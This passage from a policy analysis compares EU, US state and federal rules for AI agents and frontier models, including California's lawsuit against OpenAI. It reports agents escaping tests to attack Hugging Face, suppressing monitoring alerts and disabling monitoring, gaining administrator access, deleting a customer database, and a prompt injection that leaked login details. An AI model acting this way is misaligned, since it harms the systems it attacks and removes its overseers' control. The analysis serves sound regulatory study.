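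A system needs a fresh assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For example, if the seller of the ranking agent moves it to a new model, applicants' scores could change immediately. The seller can reduce the need for reassessment by describing planned changes in the original file. The FDA allows similar plans for AI devices but reviews them before accepting them, while under the AI Act a developer that assesses itself also approves its own plan.

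None of these duties applies to the coding agent if its seller has kept it outside the high-risk category. The high-risk rules then don't require the seller to keep logs, let anyone stop the agent, or report the incident if the agent deletes the retailer's database. The retailer has to rely on its contract, as with other software.

### Duties on the model underneath

When one company builds the model and another builds the agent, each has its own duties. A developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source. Tougher rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale, and free and open-source models are not exempt from these. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk, and the European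 Commission can designate others. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in that decision.

These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, but they don't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

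A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It asks developers to consider what a model could do as an agent, including how it might escape human control. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four jobs that a company must also assign under the code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving independent assurance that the arrangements work. The staff who do these jobs need enough money, information and computing power. Clearer responsibilities might have helped OpenAI act on the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face break-in.

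OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that followed a formal standard would be presumed to comply with the Act, but following the Code does not create that presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

The Act's rules on AI models cover only some of the failures in the previous section. They are meant to prevent harms like a mass cyberattack by agents, but the loss of one startup's data is too small to be covered. It is also unclear how far they apply to a research model that its developer never intends to release. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

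### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes and fine the developer. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. The Commission says more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market should be ready by 2027.

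Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. It therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while national authorities supervise HubSpot's agents, which run on OpenAI's models. National authorities also supervise nearly every customer that uses an agent. They remain responsible for agents for critical infrastructure, regardless of who built the model.

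For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal its records, question its staff and order it to explain how a system works. A national authority that suspects a developer of one of these systems of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will. The office is also responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires of these systems, but it hires a certifier to do the work, and the developer pays.

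This concentrates scarce expertise. It also means that two retailers using similar agents to rank job applicants could fall under different supervisory authorities simply because one agent's seller rents its model from another company.

### Dates and fines

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, largely because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
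|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and duties on staff training |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, and the AI Office's power to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including recruitment and power grids |
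| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk rules had been due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. A system already on sale when they take effect doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, though public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. Few agents are likely to benefit from this exemption for long, because they change so often.

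| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the high-risk or transparency rules | €15m or 3% |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5m or 1% |
| Breaking the general-purpose model rules | €15m or 3% |

The higher figure applies, although small and medium-sized firms generally face the lower one. A developer with €10bn in turnover could be fined €300m for breaking the high-risk rules. The AI Office can also charge the companies whose systems it supervises up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they defy an order. These sums are far larger than what CrowdStrike could owe under its contracts, but they go to public authorities rather than to customers.

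### Whether the rules fit agents

The Act has no separate legal category for agents. The European Commission says it doesn't need one, because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. Nannini and colleagues agree that the definitions are broad enough. An agent works with some autonomy, may adapt after release and affects its surroundings, which fits the Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on testing their safety.

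Gardhouse and Oueslati also accept that the Act covers agents in principle, but they object that its duties were written for a different kind of product. They identify five gaps.

The gap in performance concerns accuracy, which can only be measured against a right answer. An agent that allocates housing support has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so reasonable officials could disagree about what it should have done. This is a sound criticism of the word "accuracy" but a weaker one of testing in general, because a developer can still count how often the agent gives a home to an ineligible person or deletes a file.

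Gardhouse and Oueslati note that only model developers have to address the use of agents for cyberattacks. Agent sellers have general cybersecurity duties, but the attacks listed in the Act do not clearly include instructions hidden in a web page. In one case, an agent read such a page and sent its user's login details to an attacker. A court might well decide that hidden instructions are a form of manipulated input, which the Act does mention, but developers would want to know this before designing a product.

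Privacy problems are harder to solve by interpreting the Act. Under the Act, a developer should check a finite set of data before release, but an agent collects more data as it works and carries it from one task to another. The EU's data protection law still applies, but it too depends on knowing the purpose the data was collected for.

The equity gap includes unequal access to agents and biased decisions by them. The Act addresses bias mainly by requiring some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Private employers are mostly exempt, so the retailer could use an agent to rank job applicants without this assessment, although the seller would still have to check its data for bias.

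Finally, the oversight rules rely on a person being able to follow what the agent is doing and press a stop button in time. Gardhouse and Oueslati want more emphasis on automatic logs, which the Act already requires, and on software that detects unusual behaviour. However, logs cannot reverse a payment the agent has made. Gardhouse and Oueslati propose filling the gaps through the unfinished standards and guidance from the AI Office, without a new law. That seems realistic for the duties on high-risk agents, but it would not help with the coding agent, which falls outside the high-risk category.

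Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. An agent's behaviour may change because it remembers earlier tasks or because a supplier has updated its model. If the developer cannot trace these changes, it cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as expected when it was assessed or has become a substantially modified product that needs a new assessment.

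The argument depends on the word "untraceable". A developer could fix the model version, record every change to the agent's memory and repeat the tests before each upgrade. It could also use ordinary software outside the model to limit the agent's permissions, as Nannini and colleagues recommend, so that even an agent that had drifted could not delete a live database.

Another recommendation is to start with a complete list of what the agent can do, the systems it connects to, the data it moves and the people it affects. A company that sells an agent only for ranking applicants can write this list, but the seller of a general-purpose agent cannot complete it, because each customer adds its own tools and data after the sale.

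## What US states require and propose

US states have written two kinds of AI law. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, while Colorado regulates software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job. An AI agent that deletes a retailer's database falls largely outside both kinds of law.

### Three laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and the governor signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

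All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. California's law covers any company that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500m in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

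A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it will do about them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly also requires the plan to cover risks from the company's own use of its models, such as a model getting around oversight. New York and California require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

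When a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outsiders were involved. No official has to approve the plan or the report before the release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
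| Status | Enacted, in force | Enacted, not yet in force | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and whistleblower rules; 1 January 2028 for plans and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
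| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1m | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

Most of these details come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* adds the whistleblower comparison.

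The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10bn in revenue would pay at most 0.01% of it for a first violation, whereas the EU could fine the same company 3%. Only state attorneys general can enforce the laws (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so anyone hurt by a model has to sue under older law.

### Which incidents count

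The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

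Under SB 315, a developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

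The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents does not clearly fit this list. The agents escaped their test environment, but nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1bn. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the fourth item describes. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This disclosure, which California's lawsuit cites, may be a clearer example.

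The 72 hours also begin only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the short deadline does little if a company misses the warning signs for weeks, as OpenAI did.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor. The yearly audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers try a practice audit before the first required one.

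If a developer has promised that a second team will review its safety tests before every release, the auditor could ask for the reviews and compare their dates with the release dates. If the team had missed two reviews and this was a material departure from the plan, the auditor would record it, along with the company's reasons and a recommendation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which would have been useful to check at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

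The auditor can see any material reasonably needed for the audit, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive only a redacted version.

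The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, much like the private building inspectors the Grenfell inquiry criticised. A developer may also have few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins expect financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers to lack experience of formal audits.

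The larger weakness is that the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own plan. For example, two developers might both test how often their models can break into a company's network unaided. The first might promise to add safeguards before release if a model succeeds in more than 10% of attempts, while the second sets its limit at 50%. If each then released a model with a 30% success rate and no added safeguards, the auditor would report only the first developer for breaking its plan, although the models are equally dangerous. Both would have failed if the state had set a limit of 20%.

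Checking companies against their own plans therefore gives them a reason to promise less. The law restricts this somewhat by requiring the plan to address ten topics and the developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But a developer can still raise a limit it finds inconvenient. By contrast, the maker of an AI medical device needs the FDA to accept its tests and limits before it can use them to release updates without a new application.

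Law firms differ on what the audit will cover. Cooley expects it to examine judgements about model safety and whether precautions work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as a check of compliance with the law's framework requirements. This narrower reading better fits what the audit report must contain, which concerns compliance and internal controls. An auditor might criticise a loose limit but would have no public standard for judging it too loose.

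There is a good argument for starting this way, because nobody has yet agreed on the right limits and the EU's attempt to write technical standards is well behind schedule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Published plans also let outsiders compare companies' limits, and legislators could later make the better ones compulsory. American food factories also write their own safety plans, but the FDA can act against dangerous food even if the factory followed its plan. SB 315 gives Illinois no similar power over a dangerous model.

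An audit could also help the state investigate a developer. Cooley warns that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to consider legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. If developers use privilege widely, the auditor may see less than legislators intended.

### Permissions are left to the customer

The deletion of PocketOS's database was far below the laws' threshold for a catastrophe. The laws would probably apply to Anthropic, which built the model, but they do not require a customer to limit an agent's credentials, an agent's seller to ask for confirmation before deletions, or a cloud company to delay them. Anthropic could use its transparency report to warn customers about broad permissions, but customers wouldn't have to follow the advice.

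A much larger accident could also fall outside the laws. The CrowdStrike crash cost an estimated sum of well over $1bn, but much of that was lost business, which may not count as property damage. If an agent had sent out the same faulty update by mistake, it would not have built a weapon or committed a crime, and it might not have escaped anyone's control either if its user had authorised it to release updates.

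The three state laws focus on catastrophes and the few companies whose models might cause them. A company that sells an agent built on somebody else's model usually has no duties under these laws. Business customers can protect themselves against lesser failures through contracts and backups, but people outside those contracts can't.

### Colorado's rules for automated decisions

Colorado does regulate deployers, though for a different purpose. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad AI law, which would have required many organisations using "high-risk" AI to manage its risks, assess its effects and take steps to prevent unlawful discrimination. It never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

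On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarises the main requirements as notice, record-keeping and human review. Both developers and deployers have duties under the new law.

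The 2024 law would have required a retailer that uses an agent to rank job applicants to look for bias before anyone complained. The new law mainly requires the retailer to tell applicants about the tool, keep records and handle requests for human review. Review may help an applicant whom the agent misjudged, but bias is hard to see in a single decision. If the agent ranks older people slightly lower on average, someone would have to compare thousands of results to notice. Ordinary employment law still prohibits that discrimination, and the retailer's records could help prove it.

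If the same retailer uses an agent to repair its website, the law normally won't apply, because fixing code is not a decision about a consumer. Colorado regulates deployers based on the decisions they make about people, regardless of how much access they give the agent.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 under laws that are much older than AI agents. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

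In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He says about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. He also alleges attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. In another incident, he says, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

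The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bonta, OpenAI told the public that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state can therefore base its case on the difference between what a company promised and what it did, without first proving that the company breached an AI safety standard. Like the Illinois audit, this approach is weaker against companies that promise little.

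The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the public shares. Bonta argues that anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet could be at risk, and should not have to pay for protection against an AI company's experiments. Public nuisance law can cover dangers that affect many people. In 2019, three former makers of lead paint paid $305m to settle a California nuisance case over paint in older homes. OpenAI could argue that isolated attacks did not interfere with the public's rights to a similar degree, or that it has already fixed the problem.

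According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly, and give up profits from the violations. The state also wants OpenAI to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, but counting each misleading statement to a customer separately could make it far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted the company's misleading communications individually. The deception part of the case may therefore cost OpenAI more than the part about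 the attacks.

The state, not Hugging Face, would receive any penalty. Restitution covers money that OpenAI improperly obtained, so it would not normally pay for a victim's repairs. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover those costs.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations and would keep working with the attorney general.

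Pusateri is right that OpenAI was not alone, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models. But this does not fully answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions, which depends on what OpenAI said and did.

### What the state could and could not find out

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, about seven weeks before suing. The office alleges that the company replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. But OpenAI says it engaged constructively.

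According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told the office during the investigation that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, whereas it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Some of the difference may come from how each side defines a loss of control. Many of the 80 may also have been too minor to report under SB 53, so a subpoena can uncover events that the state's reporting law doesn't cover.

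The lawsuit lets California question OpenAI staff under oath, ask the judge to order the company to hand over documents, and seek penalties if it defies an order. The state could learn who saw the warnings in May, what they told their managers and why testing continued. Companies seldom disclose this much in voluntary reports, because they decide what to include. OpenAI, for example, set the dates for METR and Redwood Research's study.

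But a court cannot obtain records that nobody kept, and there may be none if neither OpenAI nor the victim noticed an attack. Some of Anthropic's victims did not notice theirs. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a monitoring system misses an incident, the company may have no record of it to produce when a subpoena arrives months later.

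The case can also provide only limited information about the rest of the industry, since California would need separate investigations to compare OpenAI's practices with those of Anthropic, Google or Meta. Judges often let companies keep technical documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone has to testify in public. Regular reports and audits produce less detail about a single failure, but they cover every large developer and do not depend on a victim noticing it.

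### Two stricter proposals in California

Two California bills, neither of which is law, would go further than SB 53. One, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let a state office limit deployment, and the other would place auditors inside AI companies.

Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for failing to publish or follow its plan, but officials have no general power to stop the release of a model they consider unsafe. An office that could limit deployment would be more like the federal meat inspectors who suspended production at Boar's Head. It would resemble the FDA's pre-market approval if developers had to wait for the office's consent. If developers could release models unless the office objected, officials would need to spot dangers quickly.

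Auditors inside a company could help with that. They might have seen OpenAI's warnings in late May, instead of learning about them from a report in August or a lawsuit in November. But the inspectors at Boar's Head recorded repeated violations while production continued. Auditors would therefore need the power to act on their findings, or someone else who was required to.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

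In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Just over a week later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). Illinois later passed SB 315, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state rules for AI developers.

An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Trump's order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept such laws, so a state can lose money over a law that is still valid. Only Congress, a court or a federal agency using powers that Congress gave it can override the law, and bills in Congress would do so.

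xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is harder to attack on that ground because it requires safety plans, not details of training data, and lets developers redact trade secrets. A developer could still argue that requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk violates its right to free speech.

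xAI also challenged Colorado's 2024 law. The court's temporary order did not decide whether that law was valid, and the state replaced it 17 days later. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but legislators had already spent two years delaying the law and trying to amend it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's case could also delay the replacement.

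Opponents can also argue that one state's AI rules unfairly burden business in other states. A 2023 Supreme Court decision about food makes that argument harder to win. The court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Under the decision, a state rule is not invalid just because an out-of-state company has to change its practices, though this does not protect every state AI law.

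### One rule or fifty

Supporters of state action can point out that Congress has passed no comparable law, while models are already breaking into other companies' systems. States can also try different methods. Illinois will test whether outside audits work before anyone requires them nationally, and New York has given a new office in its financial regulator the power to write detailed rules. Florida's building code is an encouraging precedent for states that act alone.

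The three frontier laws mostly create extra paperwork for companies, not the patchwork of conflicting rules that critics usually warn about. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and it can complete the audit Illinois requires without breaking any rule in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three laws already form a national standard in practice, because developers release their models across the country. A company still has to deal with three agencies, which may interpret the same words differently.

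All three states also let a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's own, if the state has designated the federal standard as substantially equivalent. In Illinois, the federal standard must include audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Trump's June 2026 order, which created a voluntary federal review of frontier models, would not obviously qualify.

The objection is stronger for rules about how companies use AI. A retailer with shops in 20 states could need different notices, records and review procedures for the same hiring agent, and it has far fewer lawyers than OpenAI to handle them. The objection would be stronger still if states could limit deployment. One state might restrict a model that another allowed, and a developer that could not easily separate its customers by state might withdraw the model everywhere. A decision by California officials could then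 prevent people in Ohio from using a model, even though Ohioans have no vote in California.

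## The case for and against approval before release

In June 2026 the US government kept finished AI models off the market, which no state has yet done. By December, Congress had several bills that would make this power permanent. Supporters and opponents both compare the idea with drug law, which requires a company to prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

### How a new drug reaches the market

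Before testing a new drug on people, a company must submit its laboratory and animal results to the FDA, and trials can begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test how well the drug works and what harm it does in perhaps a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials often do so in thousands. The company then sends all this evidence to the FDA, which aims to decide within about ten months of accepting the application. After approval, the agency can order more studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug.

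A disaster in 1937 led to this system. The S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The mixture killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. No law required the company to test it for toxicity, and the company hadn't. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

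A 1938 law made companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. Since the 1962 law that Peltzman studied, they have had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug.

### The American dispute in 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that AI models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but cancelled the event. Fortune (2026) reported that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June. Earlier drafts included a request that developers give 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the request in the final order was for no more than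 30.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are unusually good at hacking. Developers of those models can then choose to give the government access before releasing them to other trusted partners. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Tech Policy Press notes that the cancelled May draft contained the same exclusion, so neither version would have carried out Hassett's idea.

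But the exclusion did not affect the government's other powers. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group on 26 June. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI complied but said this should not "become the long-term default". For a few weeks, the country had something close to pre-market approval, but no law set out the criteria.

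In September the debate moved to the Senate, where the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were in talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

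Later that day, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry rather than regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is not binding. Under it, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

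Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the bill in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill was too weak, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

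Three newer proposals go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on 4 December.

| Proposal | What happens before a release | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer can offer the government up to 30 days' access | In force |
| Senate leaders' draft | The government can block the model, and the developer can challenge this in court | Talks stalled in September |
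| Anthropic's bill | The government can block the model if it persuades a court | Leaked in October, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate the model, and the government can block it | Revised House bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
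| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Senate bill |

MONITOR most resembles drug law since 1962. A power to block releases is closer to the 1938 drug law, because a model can go on sale if officials do nothing. Sponsors of bills that Congress has not passed by early January would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Making the developer prove its case

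Suppose government testers have 30 days to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. When the time runs out, they have finished half their tests and found nothing alarming. Under Anthropic's bill, the developer could release the model, because the government could not show an imminent risk. Under an approval system, the developer would have to wait until the other tests were done. Supporters of approval think this uncertainty should count against the developer, since it built the model and knows most about it.

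Supporters of approval also expect it to produce better information. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies needed evidence to sell them. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. The AI Agent Index found no public information for more than half of its safety entries, and a company that needed approval could not leave such gaps in its application.

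A regulator also has the most leverage before approval, when the company needs its permission to sell. AI Now argues that large technology companies can treat fines as a business expense, but cannot earn money from a product they can't sell. Drug companies have less reason to cooperate once a product is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies but had completed only 26 five years later. Plans to release AI models early in return for careful monitoring afterwards could run into the same problem.

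Companies that expect to need approval again also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell describe this incentive in the drug industry, where profits depend heavily on new products. The incentive could be at least as strong for AI developers, which replace their models far more often.

Some supporters want officials involved before a model is finished. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before deployment. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, also wants licensing to start with training. According to ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate in September to require independent examination of models both before companies use them internally and before they sell them.

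The break-in at Hugging Face supports reviewing AI agents before they are tested. It happened during OpenAI's own tests, so approval before release would have come too late. Permission to test, the first step in drug law, is a better precedent. An official reviewing the plan for such a test could have asked how OpenAI would keep the agents off the internet.

### Delay, politics and the largest firms

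In an article that AI Now quotes, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two long-standing critics of technology regulation, called an "FDA for algorithms" part of a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Requiring approval could cause serious delays. If a developer has a new model ready every four months and each review takes ten, two more models will be waiting before the first gets a decision. Customers would go without the benefits in the meantime, and that loss is less visible than the harm from approving a dangerous product.

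Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI argued in June that keeping powerful models from those who defend computer networks leaves critical infrastructure more exposed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). A good approval system could release a model to defenders first, as the government did with Mythos 5. It could also set a deadline for decisions, but England's building regulator has often missed its deadlines by months. If the law let a model go on sale once the deadline passed, models would be released before an understaffed agency had finished checking them.

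Opponents also fear that politicians would use approval to reward friends and punish critics, and the events of 2026 make this more plausible. Some of Trump's allies publicly blamed Anthropic for the need for more scrutiny in the same month that the government restricted the company's models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalised its voluntary testing rules but not published them. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were informally reporting to the White House.

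None of this proves that officials treated a company unfairly. Supporters of approval can reply that these events happened without an approval law, and that a law with published criteria and a right to go to court would leave less room for favouritism. This is a good reply if the criteria are specific, but a law that let officials refuse any model they considered "unacceptable" would make the risk of favouritism permanent.

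Another objection is that requiring approval would protect established companies, because small developers can less easily afford a year of tests. AI Now accepts that the FDA's requirements hinder competition, and criticises a funding system that makes the agency accountable to the companies that pay its fees. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the Senate in 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A law could exempt small developers by covering only the most expensive models.

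Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a few large firms, because a regulator can keep track of them. But those firms would also find it easier to influence the regulator.

Many opponents of approval would rely on lawsuits and companies' own standards instead. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many industries use these alongside approval, so their usefulness doesn't show that approval is unnecessary. Lawsuits also can't fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns.

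### Does the Constitution protect a model's release?

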